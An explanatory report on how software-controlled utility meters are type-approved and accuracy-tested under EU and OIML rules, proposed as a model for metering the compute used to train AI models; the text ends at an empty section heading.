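# Type approval of software-controlled meters as a model for metering AI compute

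## How a meter is approved for legal use, and why AI compute is compared with it

Legal metrology is measurement that is regulated by law because payments, taxes or penalties depend on the result. It covers instruments such as electricity meters, fuel dispensers, shop scales and taximeters. Its main procedure is type approval, in which an authority, or an organisation working under one, examines an instrument's design and decides whether it meets the legal requirements before anyone bills with it. These instruments now rely heavily on software, so the examination covers the software too.

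In the last few years, lawmakers have begun to base legal duties on another quantity, the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Developers calculate this amount themselves, and no approved instrument checks their figures. Engineers have proposed putting meters in or beside AI chips to do this. The approval process for electricity meters is an established way to decide whether two parties with opposing interests can both rely on such a device.

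### One electricity meter, from design file to removal

A manufacturer that wants to sell a household electricity meter in the European Union must comply with *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Measuring Instruments Directive. The manufacturer first compiles a technical file containing drawings and circuit plans, production procedures, flow diagrams of the logic, general information on the software, test results, and the places where the seals will go. It must keep this file for ten years after the meter goes on the market. The manufacturer remains responsible for showing conformity throughout, on the reasoning that it knows the design and the production line best.

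The manufacturer then sends the file, usually with a specimen, to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to examine instruments and issue certificates. EU law calls this step type examination. *Directive 2014/31/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the parallel EU law on shop scales and similar weighing instruments, defines it as the step in which a notified body examines an instrument's technical design, and verifies and attests that the design meets the requirements. For an electricity meter, this means a software review and laboratory tests against the maximum permissible errors (the largest errors the rules allow under stated conditions). If the meter passes, the body issues an EU-type examination certificate, which is valid for ten years and can be renewed. The certificate covers a design, so a manufacturer who later changes that design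 in a way that may affect conformity has to apply for an addition to the certificate, which is a real burden for a product whose software changes often.

The manufacturer chooses the notified body and is its client, which seems to weaken the body's independence. The European Union's directive bars the body's managers and assessors from designing, making, selling, buying, owning or using the meters they assess, and their pay may not depend on the number or results of their assessments. The Commission and the other member states can also object before a new body starts work, within two weeks if an accreditation certificate supports its designation and within two months if none does.

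A design certificate does not establish that each manufactured meter matches the design. EU law offers manufacturers a set of standard procedures, called modules, for showing that their meters match, and four of them are relevant here.

| Module | What happens | What the notified body issues |
|---|---|---|
| B: type examination | The notified body examines the design, usually with a specimen | EU-type examination certificate |
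| D: production quality assurance | The manufacturer tests its own meters under a quality system that the notified body assesses and audits | Approval of the quality system |
| F: product verification | The notified body tests every meter, or a random sample from each lot | Certificate of conformity for the meters or lots it has checked |
| H1: full quality assurance with design examination | The manufacturer runs design, production and final testing under one quality system, and the notified body examines the design separately | Approval of the quality system and an EU design examination certificate |

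For electricity meters, European Union law lets the manufacturer choose module B with D, B with F, or H1 alone. Under B with D, which suits mass production, it is quite possible that no outsider ever tests a given installed meter. Under B with F, the notified body tests the meters itself, either every one or a statistical sample. If it samples, a lot with 1% faulty meters must pass about 95% of the time, and a lot with 7% faulty meters only about 5% of the time. The law therefore accepts that a few faulty meters will get through.

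The manufacturer then adjusts the meter, seals it where the file specifies, and signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility. It applies the CE mark, followed directly by a rectangle containing a capital M and the last two digits of the year. Next comes the number of the notified body that controlled production, which is either indelible or destroyed by removal. A manufacturer may submit parts of a meter for separate evaluation, but WELMEC's *Modular evaluation of Active electrical energy meters* (2025) reserves the M and the notified body's number for complete instruments and for sub-assemblies that the directive itself provides for.

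The directive covers instruments that are new to the EU market. Once the utility has installed a meter, national law sets how long it may stay in service and who checks it again. Germany, for example, has generally allowed electronic household meters eight years before a new verification, the check that an individual instrument matches its approved type and measures within its limits. A German utility can extend the period for a whole batch if a random sample passes. The state verification authority or a recognised test centre does the work, which results in a new verification mark.

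Most meters stay in legal use until the utility removes them at the end of such a period. A manufacturer that has reason to believe a meter does not conform must act sooner. It must correct the fault, withdraw meters still in the supply chain, or recall those that customers already have, and it must tell the national authorities if the meters present a risk. Authorities can order the same steps, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. If a certificate merely expires, the manufacturer can no longer put new meters on the market under it, but installed meters remain in use under national rules.

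### Who writes the rules

Five sets of texts stand behind this one meter, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

The most general rules come from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body that tries to make national rules consistent. According to *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (OIML, 2023), OIML Recommendations are model regulations that member states are to implement "to the greatest possible extent", while OIML Documents are only informative. *General requirements* is itself a Document, intended mainly for the OIML committees that write Recommendations for particular kinds of instrument. The Recommendation for electricity meters is R 46.

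OIML also runs a certificate system, which replaced two older schemes on 1 January 2018, according to ILAC, the association of accreditation bodies. An OIML certificate attests that a type met a Recommendation at the time of testing. It does not by itself permit anyone to sell or use the meter, but it can spare the manufacturer a second round of tests. OIML (2024) lists the national bodies that have declared they will base their own approval on its certificates or test reports. OIML's *Info for manufacturers* sets out two levels of commitment. Under Scheme A, the participating authorities agree in principle to accept the reports, and one that refuses a certificate must give its reasons in writing, unless the results came from the manufacturer's own laboratory. Under Scheme B, acceptance is voluntary. Neither scheme, therefore, strictly obliges participating countries to recognise each other's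 results.

The EU directive is legally binding, but it sets broad essential requirements, which a manufacturer may meet with any technical solution that works. If a meter follows a harmonised European standard, or the parts of an OIML Recommendation that the Commission has listed, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements those texts cover. The European Commission's *Commission Communication in the framework of the implementation of Directive 2014/32/EU* (2017) lists which of the directive's electricity-meter requirements R 46 covers. The presumption of conformity gives a model regulation with no direct force legal effect in Europe. The directive also lets member states decide whether to require approved instruments for a given task, but a state that does not require them must explain why to the Commission and the other states.

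WELMEC, a cooperation between the legal metrology authorities of the EU and EFTA countries, publishes guides that fill in the detail. Its *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026) describes the guides as "purely advisory" and allows for other approaches, but in practice they are influential. WELMEC (2022) has an entry on the mandatory content of an electricity meter's type examination certificate, and ITE, a Spanish body that assesses electricity meters, includes specific editions of the guides in its own criteria (ITE 2024). ITE moved to the 2022 edition of the software guide in February 2024 and to the 2023 edition in April. A manufacturer may depart from the guide, but it then has to persuade an examiner who is using it.

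National law is the last step in the chain and governs what happens after a meter is installed, as the German example shows. It also provides for inspectors and penalties.

The United States divides the work differently. The National Conference on Weights and Measures, an association in which state and local officials vote, agrees on changes to Handbook 44, a code of specifications and tolerances for weighing and measuring devices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then publishes the updated handbook each year, but it becomes binding only when a state adopts it. The Conference also runs the National Type Evaluation Program (NTEP), which tests designs against the handbook and issues certificates of conformance. State or local inspectors then check individual devices in use. This system covers fuel dispensers and trade scales, but most household electricity meters fall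 outside it because state utility commissions oversee them under separate standards.

### The 2026 amendment

*Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is the first substantial change to the EU's technical rules since 2004. According to its second recital, the technical requirements had not changed for more than 20 years, while new instruments outside their scope appeared on the market. The 2014 directive was largely a recast of the 2004 directive.

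The amendment adds two kinds of instrument to the original ten, namely measuring systems for electric vehicle charging and for compressed gas dispensers, including hydrogen. It extends the rules for thermal energy meters to cooling, and those for gas meters to hydrogen and other fuel gases. It also covers direct-current electricity meters. Member states had disagreed about whether the old text already applied to these, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Note for European Union Legislation/Documents* (2026).

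The change most relevant to computing equipment concerns displays. Until now, the customer had to be able to read the result on a display under metrological control. Under the amended text, gas and electricity meters may use a remote display, and a charging station may send the result to the driver's own device. In return, the result must be traceable to the instrument, and security measures must provide evidence of any tampering. Agence Europe's *Council of EU adopts its position on adaptation of Measuring Instruments Directive* reports that in October 2025 the Council still wanted gas and electricity meters to have their own display. The final text dropped that condition.

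The amendment does not change the directive's short general requirement that manufacturers identify and secure the software critical to measurement. That wording has been in place since 2004, and WELMEC has repeatedly revised its guidance on it. WELMEC recast its software guides in 2026, and it suggests the 2025 edition of the main guide as a fallback for 18 months in case examiners have trouble with the new approach. Keeping the legal wording stable while updating the guidance often seems to have worked well enough for software. It did not help with charging stations, because guidance cannot add an instrument to the directive's list.

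The Commission made its proposal on 29 November 2024, and negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a compromise on 18 November 2025, as Europalov's *Måleinstrumentdirektivet* records. Parliament adopted the text on 10 February 2026 by 594 votes to 25, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Amending the Measuring Instruments Directive* (2026).

The directive entered into force on 9 April 2026, the twentieth day after its publication in the Official Journal on 20 March. That date also appears in the directive's articles and in *Amendment to Directive 2014/32/EU on measuring instruments* (2026) by ÚNMZ, the Czech standards office. The British department gives 10 April instead.

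The directive changes little for manufacturers at first. Member states have until 10 April 2028 to write it into national law and must apply it from 10 October 2028. New charging and gas-dispensing systems that meet a member state's existing national law may still go on the market until 10 April 2030, and nobody has to refit installed ones. Certificates issued before 10 October 2028 remain valid until they expire or until 10 April 2038, whichever comes first. The European Union also lets notified bodies start work early on gas, electricity and thermal energy meters under the new rules, because a shortage of qualified examiners could otherwise delay the rollout.

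### The compute problem

The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if its training took a total of more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that chips use for fractions. A developer whose model crosses this threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It then has extra duties on model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security, unless it can show that its model does not pose systemic risk. These provisions have applied since August 2025, and the Commission may change the threshold by delegated act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations and includes later fine-tuning in the count. An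 executive order of October 2023 set a US federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

All of these rules depend on a number that the developer supplies. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept two ways of estimating it. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved, or it can calculate the number of operations from the model's architecture and the amount of training data. The guidelines ask for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. By comparison, the least accurate class of charging-station meter allowed by the 2026 directive must stay within 2% over most of its current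 range under reference conditions. The comparison is a little unfair, because a compute estimate needs to be precise only near the threshold, while a meter used for billing must be precise at all levels of use. But a developer close to the threshold has an incentive to choose the lower of two defensible estimates, and outsiders have no meter they can use to check it.

AI chips contain hardware performance counters that might serve as meters. These registers count internal events, such as instructions executed, and chip makers include them mainly so that programmers can find out why their code runs slowly. Each register counts whatever runs on one chip, but the legal threshold applies to one model, whose training may occupy thousands of chips for months and share them with other work. Metering electricity is easier because a meter reports one total for one circuit. For vehicle charging, European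 Union law even specifies the exact point where the measurement must be accurate, which is where the vehicle connects.

A chip maker could not apply for a certificate under the Measuring Instruments Directive today, because the directive applies only to the kinds of instrument it lists. Its purposes would extend to AI, since it allows states to require approved instruments for reasons of public safety as well as fair trade. But a compute meter would need its own annex, with a defined quantity and permissible errors, before any notified body could examine one under the directive. For charging stations, the process takes nearly four years from the Commission's proposal to the date of application, even though the definition of a kilowatt-hour was already agreed.

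## Accuracy classes and the tests behind them

The Measuring Instruments Directive sets permissible errors as percentages, but these mean little without the conditions under which they apply. A meter can meet a 2% limit far more easily in a laboratory at 20 °C than in a street cabinet in January.

### What counts as an error

The error of indication is the value an instrument shows minus the true value. Laboratories usually state it as a percentage:

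relative error = (indicated value − true value) ÷ true value × 100%

An electricity meter that shows 102 kWh when the household has used 100 kWh has an error of +2%. Nobody can know the true value exactly, so a test laboratory uses the reading of a much more accurate instrument in its place.

Annex I of the European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU* (2014) defines most of the other terms. An influence quantity is anything other than the measurand (the quantity the instrument is meant to measure) that affects the result, such as the temperature around an electricity meter. The rated operating conditions are the ranges of the measurand and the influence quantities within which the instrument normally works. For alternating-current electricity meters, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/706* (2026) requires these ranges to include at least 90% to 110% of the reference voltage and 98% to 102%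 of the reference frequency. The maximum permissible error applies within the rated operating conditions, and normally covers both readings that are too high and readings that are too low.

A disturbance, such as a burst of voltage spikes, is an influence quantity that lies outside the rated conditions but within a limit the rules specify. If the manufacturer has stated no rated range for an influence quantity, it always counts as a disturbance. The rules set a critical change value for disturbances, the size at which a change in the result becomes undesirable. This value is 2% for a class B electricity meter in a radio-frequency field.

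Repeatability is the agreement between successive measurements of the same thing under the same conditions, and reproducibility is the agreement when the place or the user changes. The directive requires only that the differences be "small when compared with the MPE", the maximum permissible error. WELMEC's *Common application for utility meters (water meters and thermal energy meters)* (2025) sets a numerical limit for repeatability. The standard deviation of three measurements at one flow rate may not exceed a third of the MPE, so a cold-water meter with a 2% MPE may have a standard deviation of up to about 0.67%. WELMEC gives no such figure for reproducibility.

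Durability is an instrument's stability over a period that the manufacturer estimates. After an endurance test, an ordinary fuel meter's result may have changed by at most 0.3%, and a water meter's by at most 1.5% in its main range. The directive's annex on electricity meters sets no equivalent limit, so only the general requirement of "adequate stability" applies to them.

### The limits for four instruments

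An accuracy class is a label for a set of limits. The table below gives the directive's limits for new instruments and the OIML Recommendation for each kind of instrument. The electricity figures apply from 5 °C to 30 °C, for single-phase meters and for three-phase meters with a balanced load.

| Instrument | OIML Recommendation | Class | Limit in the main range | Limit at low flow, current or quantity |
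|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | R 46 | A | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| | | B | 2% | 2% |
| | | C | 0.7% | 1% |
| Water meter, up to 30 °C | R 49 | none in the directive | 2% | 5% |
| Water meter, above 30 °C | R 49 | none in the directive | 3% | 5% |
| Fuel dispenser, petrol or diesel | R 117 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% at the smallest approved delivery |
| Gas meter | R 137 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 3% |
| | | 1.0 | 1% | 2% |

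The directive and the Recommendations do not match exactly. For gas meters, the European Commission compares the directive with R 137 and marks each of the directive's requirements as covered, partially covered, not covered or not relevant. "Covered" can mean that R 137 is stricter, or that it prescribes one of several solutions the directive allows. A manufacturer that relies on a Recommendation therefore has to check the list for requirements that the Recommendation does not fully cover.

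The error limits for electricity meters widen in heat and cold. For class A meters at normal loads, the European Union allows errors of 4.5% between 30 °C and 40 °C, 7% up to 55 °C and 9% above that, with similar steps at low temperatures. A member state that requires metering in homes must accept class A meters, although it may require class B for specified purposes. For commercial and light industrial use, it must accept class B and may sometimes require class C.

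These electricity limits apply to a combined error. The laboratory measures the effect of each influence separately, squares the effects, adds the squares and takes the square root. Other rules start from a narrower figure, the base maximum permissible error, which applies when only the load varies and everything else stays at reference conditions. They then allow a further shift for each influence. OIML (2012) defines both terms in R 46, and the 2026 annex on vehicle charging follows the same pattern. Take a class A charging station on alternating current. Its base limit is 2% over most of its current range, and it may shift by another 1% with voltage, 0.8% with frequency and 0.1% per degree of temperature. For a change of 20 degrees, the overall limit is:

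√(2² + 1² + 0.8² + 2²) = 3.1%

Simple addition would give 5.8%. The square-root rule assumes that the separate effects are unlikely to reach their worst values together and in the same direction. Class letters are a poor guide for comparing different kinds of instrument, because "class A" means 3.5% including the influences for an electricity meter, but 2% excluding them for a charging station.

Small deliveries of fuel are hard to measure accurately, so the European Union sets a minimum error allowance, E<sub>min</sub>, for each fuel dispenser. Where the smallest approved delivery is at least two litres, E<sub>min</sub> is twice that delivery multiplied by the class percentage. A class 0.5 dispenser approved for deliveries from five litres has an E<sub>min</sub> of 2 × 5 × 0.005 = 0.05 litres. It may be wrong by up to 1% on a five-litre delivery and up to 0.5% on ten litres or more. The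 0.5% limit applies to the whole system, while the limits for the flow meter inside it and the calculator are 0.3% and 0.05%.

Gas billing involves further steps, each with its own error limit. A volume conversion device converts the metered volume to standard temperature and pressure, because gas expands when it warms. Under the 2026 text, the device's permissible error is 0.5% at about 20 °C with normal humidity and power supply. Across its rated operating conditions, the limit is 0.7% for devices that correct for temperature alone and 1% for the others. All three limits were already in the 2014 directive. The 2026 amendment adds a limit of 0.05% for the calculation that turns volume or mass into energy, which the Council of the European Union justified by the need for harmonised criteria in conformity assessment. The amendment also creates two classes, 0.5% and 1%, for devices that determine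 the gas's calorific value, which is the heat a given quantity releases when burned.

Each of these limits covers only the errors of the component being approved. If a class 1.5 gas meter, a 1% conversion device, a 1% calorific value device and the energy calculation were all at their error limits in the same direction, the customer's bill would be off by about 3.6%, more than twice the gas meter's own limit.

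### How a laboratory tests a type

The manufacturer first declares the conditions in which the instrument will work. It picks upper and lower temperatures from a fixed list that runs from −40 °C to 70 °C, one of three classes for vibration and shock, and normally one of three for electromagnetic conditions. These choices determine the tests, so the certificate covers only the declared conditions.

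The laboratory needs reference equipment that is traceable to national standards, which means that an unbroken chain of calibrations connects the equipment to the standard kept by a national metrology institute. Each calibration adds some uncertainty, which must be stated. For example, a test laboratory might compare its reference meter with a better one at a calibration laboratory, which has compared its own meter with the national standard.

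WELMEC's *Common application for utility meters* (2022), which covers gas and electricity, recommends that the uncertainty of the test equipment stay below one fifth of the permissible error for type examination and below one third for production tests. It states uncertainty at a level that covers about 95% of cases. For a class B electricity meter with a 2% limit, the equipment's uncertainty should be below 0.4% when a notified body examines the type.

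Sometimes no laboratory can reduce its measurement uncertainty to one fifth of the permissible error at reasonable cost. For water and heat meters, WELMEC then lets the manufacturer and the test authority agree on a tighter limit, equal to 6/5 of the permissible error minus the uncertainty. With a permissible error of 2% and an uncertainty of 0.6%, the meter would have to stay within 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8%. Less accurate equipment therefore makes the test harder to pass. When an authority checks meters already on the market, the uncertainty instead favours the manufacturer. The authority may declare a meter non-conforming only if its average error exceeds the permissible error plus the uncertainty, which would be 2.6% in the same example.

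The accuracy tests cover the instrument's whole range. A water meter has four defined flow rates, and the European Union fixes the ratios between them. A household meter with a permanent flow rate of 2,500 litres an hour must have a minimum flow rate of 62.5 litres an hour or less. If the minimum is exactly 62.5, the meter must be accurate to within 5% from there to 100 litres an hour, and to within 2% from 100 up to a short overload of 3,125. An electricity meter has a similar series of defined currents. It must start to register at a declared starting current, and must register nothing when there is voltage but no current.

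The laboratory then changes one influence at a time and holds the others near their reference values. The tests vary with the instrument. For water meters, the Australian version of R 49, by the National Measurement Institute (NMI, 2022), includes tests for water temperature, pressure, reverse flow, disturbed flow and magnetic fields. WELMEC also wants meters tested in the positions installers may use. Practice has sometimes lagged behind the rules. According to WELMEC's *Common application of MI-005 and R117-1* (2016), laboratories did not customarily run vibration tests on the electronics of fuel dispensers under the 1995 edition of R 117.

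The tests vary one influence at a time because testing every combination of temperature, voltage, frequency and load would take far too long. But a meter in a hot cabinet with a distorted supply is exposed to both influences at once, and the square-root rule will underestimate the combined error if one influence increases the error caused by the other.

For electromagnetic disturbances, the electricity annex separates lasting effects from brief ones. Under a lasting disturbance the reading may change only by the critical change value for the class. For fast bursts of voltage spikes, that is 6% in class A, 4% in class B and 2% in class C. During a brief disturbance the meter may stop working for a moment, but it must recover, keep its earlier data and not change its register by more than:

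critical change value in kWh = m × U<sub>n</sub> × I<sub>max</sub> × 10⁻⁶

Here m is the number of measuring elements, U<sub>n</sub> the reference voltage in volts and I<sub>max</sub> the maximum current in amperes. For a single-phase meter at 230 volts and 60 amperes, the result is 0.0138 kWh, the energy consumed in 3.6 seconds at full load.

Tests can only show how a meter responds to the disturbances they include. WELMEC warned in 2022 that inverters and similar equipment can considerably affect meters at frequencies up to 150 kHz. R 46 and the European meter standard did not test that range, and laboratories have measured large errors in approved meters under such conditions. As an interim measure, WELMEC added a test from another standard and required manufacturers to tell the notified body how they had dealt with the problem. For disturbances between 2 and 150 kHz, the 2026 annex on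 vehicle charging now sets a limit of 3% for class A and 2% for classes B and C.

The endurance test comes last because it wears the instrument out. A manufacturer with a family of similar water meters does not have to run it on every size. Under WELMEC's guide, the manufacturer tests the size that wears the most, or the smallest size if the meters have no moving parts.

### New meters and meters in use

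WELMEC applies the limits for new meters to a meter repaired before its first use. Once a meter is in service and national law takes over, countries usually allow more error. Germany, for example, generally permits twice the error it allows for a new instrument. Parts wear, and field checks are less precise than laboratory tests, so an inspector who applied the original limit would reject many meters that had aged normally. An older European standard for water meters, in its Slovenian edition (SIST, 2007), also has a separate clause for maximum permissible errors in service.

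The EU rules limit a meter's error after an endurance test that simulates its working life. In its main range, a cold-water meter may have an error of 2.5% after the test, compared with 2% when new. The limit for a class 1.5 gas meter doubles after the test, to 3% in the main range, while a class 1.0 gas meter must stay within its original 1%. The error permitted for a class 1.5 meter is therefore 1.5 times that for a class 1.0 meter when new and three times after the test.

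Replacing a component can also change a meter's error. NMI's *OIML R 137-1&2:2012 (E)* (2019) limits the error caused by exchanging a component of a gas meter, such as an ultrasonic sensor, to one third of the permissible error. Exchangeable components can be approved only if the meter is verified again after the exchange.

### What the limits are worth to a customer

This example uses a household that buys 3,500 kWh of electricity a year at €0.30 per kWh and a driver who buys 50 litres of petrol at €1.60 per litre. Both prices are round assumptions. The electricity meter works at normal loads between 5 °C and 30 °C.

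| Purchase | Class | Limit | Largest error in quantity | Largest error in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 3,500 kWh | A | 3.5% | 122.5 kWh | €36.75 |
| | B | 2% | 70 kWh | €21.00 |
| | C | 0.7% | 24.5 kWh | €7.35 |
| Petrol, 50 litres | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.25 litres | €0.40 |
| | 0.3, if the manufacturer chooses it | 0.3% | 0.15 litres | €0.24 |

Dispensers for liquefied gas belong to class 1.0, so a 50-litre purchase could be wrong by half a litre.

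The household has the same meter for years, so if it reads high, every bill is high. The driver uses many pumps. If every pump erred against the driver by the maximum allowed, the driver would lose 13 litres over 52 purchases, worth €20.80. If the errors were independent and spread evenly between the two limits, they would mostly cancel, and the year's total would typically be off by about one litre in either direction.

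### The rule against one-sided error

Under the directive, each of the four instruments in the table also "shall not exploit the MPEs or systematically favour any party". Without this rule, a manufacturer could set every electricity meter to read 3% high and still meet the class A limit. The utility, which chooses and buys the meters, might want such a setting because it would increase customers' bills.

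Across a whole country, small meter errors add up to large sums if they all point the same way. Suppose a million households each use 3,500 kWh a year. With class A meters whose errors are independent and spread evenly within ±3.5%, the total billed would typically be wrong by about 70,000 kWh, worth some €21,000. With class C meters that all read 0.7% high, the households would pay for 24.5 million kWh they never used, worth €7.35 million. The total error would be about 350 times as large, even though class C is the more accurate class. Real meters of one design share some of their errors, so assuming independence understates the likely error in the class A total, which is a further reason to control the shared part directly. The size of the limit still matters a great deal to an individual household, because errors can't average out across meters when it has only one.

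WELMEC's 2025 guide sets a numerical limit under the rule for water and heat meters. Manufacturers must adjust meters as close to zero error as the design allows. If an adjustable meter has errors of the same sign across its whole range, none of them may exceed half the permissible error. A cold-water meter that always reads high must therefore stay within 1% in its main range, where the ordinary limit is 2%. Manufacturers must keep the test results so that the notified body can check the adjustment, and they may not pick favourable meters out of a batch. If a meter cannot be adjusted, the manufacturer's quality system must control the bias another way, for instance by checking the distribution of errors in each batch.

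The directive also forbids undue bias in utility meters outside their controlled range. Without this rule, a manufacturer could comply at every test point and still gain from biased readings below the lowest test point, such as those of a trickle of water or a standby current.

One-sided error is more serious for a compute threshold than for a utility bill. A utility bills every month, so a high reading can offset an earlier low one. But a single low compute estimate can release a developer from a legal duty for a whole model, even if estimates are accurate on average across many models.

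Even for water meters, the half-limit rule has a weakness, because it applies only when all the errors have the same sign. A meter that reads 1.9% high at the flow rates a household uses most, and 0.1% low at a rate it hardly ever uses, is not covered. The general duty to adjust towards zero still applies, but it sets no numerical limit, so an examiner would have to argue that the manufacturer could have done better.

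## How a meter's software is separated and examined

Accuracy tests show how a meter behaves with the software its manufacturer gave the laboratory. If someone later raises the calibration factor of an installed electricity meter by 10%, the household's bills rise by 10%, whatever the meter's accuracy class. Type approval therefore also has to establish which parts of the software can affect the reading and whether the manufacturer has protected them well enough.

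### Which software is legally relevant

OIML defines "legally relevant" as subject to legal control, and lets the committee for each kind of instrument decide what that includes. Under WELMEC's more practical test for the EU directives, software is legally relevant if the instrument needs it to meet the essential requirements, or if it can affect whether the instrument meets them. A program that plays no part in measuring therefore still counts if it can change a reading.

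To find the legally relevant parts, WELMEC suggests imagining the measurement chain, the path from the physical quantity to the displayed value and unit. In an electricity meter, the chain starts at the current and voltage sensors. A converter turns their signals into numbers, a program calculates the energy from them, a register stores the total, and the display shows it in kilowatt-hours. Every component and software module on this path is legally relevant. So are the calibration factors, the settings for range and unit, the code that guards against tampering, and the records it produces.

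The instrument's purpose determines what falls outside the chain. WELMEC gives the example of a voltmeter that also shows the date and time. Its clock is not legally relevant, because the voltmeter measures voltage without it. In an electricity meter with a cheaper night rate, the clock is legally relevant because an error in the time could assign energy to the wrong rate.

Many instruments run on a general operating system, which may be legally relevant as a whole, in part or not at all. According to WELMEC, the relevant parts in most cases include:

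- the boot loader, which starts the system
- the kernel, the core that controls memory and processor time
- interfaces, resource management and user administration
- mathematical and cryptographic libraries
- configuration files.

The measuring program gets its memory from the kernel, so a modified kernel could change a reading without altering the measuring program. A modified cryptographic library could accept a forged signature. For a scale built on an ordinary PC, the list includes a large amount of code that the scale's manufacturer did not write and that no examiner could read in full.

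Until 2025, WELMEC's guide exempted an operating system from its special requirements under certain conditions, for example if the system did not let anyone load or change programs. The 2026 guides drop the exemption. A manufacturer may still set up the system this way, and the examiner then only has to check that the setup is correct.

### Separating the rest

If an instrument's software is a single block, all of it is legally relevant, and the manufacturer cannot change a menu without changing the approved design. Software separation avoids this. OIML defines it as a division into legally relevant modules and other modules, which communicate through a software interface. A module may be a program, a subroutine, a library or a set of parameters, together with the memory it uses.

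The legally relevant part of the software needs a protective interface, a module that handles all incoming data and blocks anything that could improperly influence the measurement. The manufacturer must document every command that the interface accepts, and each command must have a definite effect. The approval authority decides whether those effects are acceptable.

OIML illustrates this with an electricity meter that has an optical port. Another device can request particular readings through the port, and the meter returns them with the time and the unit. It returns an error message for any other command. A switch inside the sealed housing selects between a secured mode and a free mode. The meter accepts a command to adjust the calibration factor only in free mode, so anyone using that command must first break the seal.

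Separation is harder on a general-purpose computer, where other programs run beside the legally relevant one. In one of OIML's examples, a sealed component does the measuring and encrypts the data, and only the legally relevant program on the computer has the key. Other programs cannot read the data or use them to produce a result. This works only if the key stays secret. OIML accepts that a manufacturer may be unable to secure software on a smartphone fully. In that case, the sealed instrument can sign its result cryptographically, and the phone shows the result next to a two-dimensional barcode containing the signature. Either party can then check the signature.

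The modules also need separate identification. Under OIML's rules, at least one part of an instrument's software identification must be reserved for the legal purpose, and any change to the software requires a new identification. In OIML's example, a flow computer's version number has three parts, one each for the core that counts pulses, the conversion function and the menu language. If the manufacturer adds a language, only the last part changes, so an inspector can see that the counting software has not changed.

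An altered program could still display the old version number. For instruments with a raised risk, OIML suggests that the software calculate a checksum of its own executable code, a short value that changes when the code changes. This detects accidental changes and clumsy alterations, but it is weaker against a program written to deceive, because that program calculates the checksum itself and could display the expected value instead.

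The older editions of WELMEC's guide covered separation in an optional set of requirements called Extension S. It required all legally relevant code and parameters to be in a clearly bounded part of the software. Data could pass between this part and the rest only through a protective interface, and customers had to be able to tell the official reading from anything else on the display. Separation is still voluntary in the 2026 guides.

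Separating the software lets the manufacturer change the part that is not legally relevant. For an ordinary meter, WELMEC requires the binary code of the legally relevant software to be identical to that of the approved type, but it doesn't require this of the other software. A manufacturer can therefore add a consumption graph to new meters without applying for another approval, as long as the graph cannot influence the measurement. National law determines whether anyone may change the software of a meter already on the market.

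The examiner therefore has to approve a boundary that must hold against any software the manufacturer later installs, including programs not yet written. Testing it with the current consumption graph gives little evidence that it will hold against next year's version.

### What the 2026 guides require

The 2025 guide grouped its requirements largely by technology, with separate extensions for storage, transmission, software downloads, operating systems and separation. The recast replaces them with one general rule and a list of attacks. The revision history of WELMEC's *Software Examination by Means of Risk Assessment* (2026) dates the recast to June 2026, so the 18 months in which the 2025 edition remains an alternative should end around December 2027.

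The general rule, core requirement R1 in WELMEC's *Software Guide* (2026), requires adequate protection of all an instrument's assets to ensure their integrity, authenticity and availability. Core requirements R2 and R3 cover the records a meter keeps of changes.

There are six assets:

- the software
- the parameters
- the measurement data
- the measurement result
- the evidence of an intervention, meaning a lasting trace that someone has changed something protected
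- the inscriptions, such as the CE mark.

WELMEC derived this list by going through Annex I of the Measuring Instruments Directive. For example, the directive limits a meter's errors, so the measurement result has to be an asset. WELMEC expects the list to cover new technology as long as Annex I stays the same. Its analysis still uses the old rule that every utility meter must have its own display. The 2026 amendment relaxes that rule for gas and electricity meters, so WELMEC will have to revisit at least the entry based on it.

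Integrity means that nobody has changed an asset by accident or without permission. Authenticity means that the asset is the same one that an authorised source stored, sent or processed, where the source is the meter's legally relevant software or, for an update, the manufacturer. Availability means that the asset is there when the instrument needs it. WELMEC requires confidentiality only for secrets, such as keys, that protect these three properties.

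R1 applies to every copy of an asset, so a raw reading needs protection on its way from the sensor to the processor, as does the processed reading on its way to the display. The 2025 guide's storage rules covered only measurement data in long-term storage. The recast also covers stored software, parameters and logs.

Under these guides, a manufacturer can protect an asset by making changes to it either impossible or detectable. A meter whose software someone can alter may therefore still pass, if the alteration leaves a trace and triggers an appropriate response.

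The examiner lists an instrument's assets and checks how each is protected against 13 generic attack vectors, the technical steps someone could use to carry out a threat. The codes below are WELMEC's.

| Code | How the influence happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IIP1 | Other functions of the instrument take resources from the measurement | A clean-up of the storage slows the measuring program |
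| III1 | An attacker works through the user interface | Someone types an undocumented command |
| IIB1 | An attacker interferes while the instrument starts | Someone changes the start-up settings |
| IIA1 | An attacker misuses the operating system | Someone gets into the administrator account |
| IIN1 | Legally non-relevant software interferes | A second program overwrites readings |
| IIC1 | An attacker obtains or plants secrets | Someone reads a key from memory |
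| IIR1 | An attacker replaces physical parts inside the instrument | Someone swaps a memory chip that holds parameters |
| III2 | An attacker connects a device to a hardware interface | Someone plugs in a storage stick |
| IID1 | An attacker downloads legally relevant software to the instrument | The download deletes traces of earlier changes |
| IIR2 | An attacker replaces or removes a complete component | Someone exchanges the sensor |
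| IIT1 | An attacker intercepts data between components | Someone records an old reading and sends it again |
| IIA2 | Someone changes an asset by accident | A user deletes data after a sale |
| IIS1 | The software has an unclear or duplicate identification | Two different versions have the same number |

### Other software, the boot process and stolen secrets

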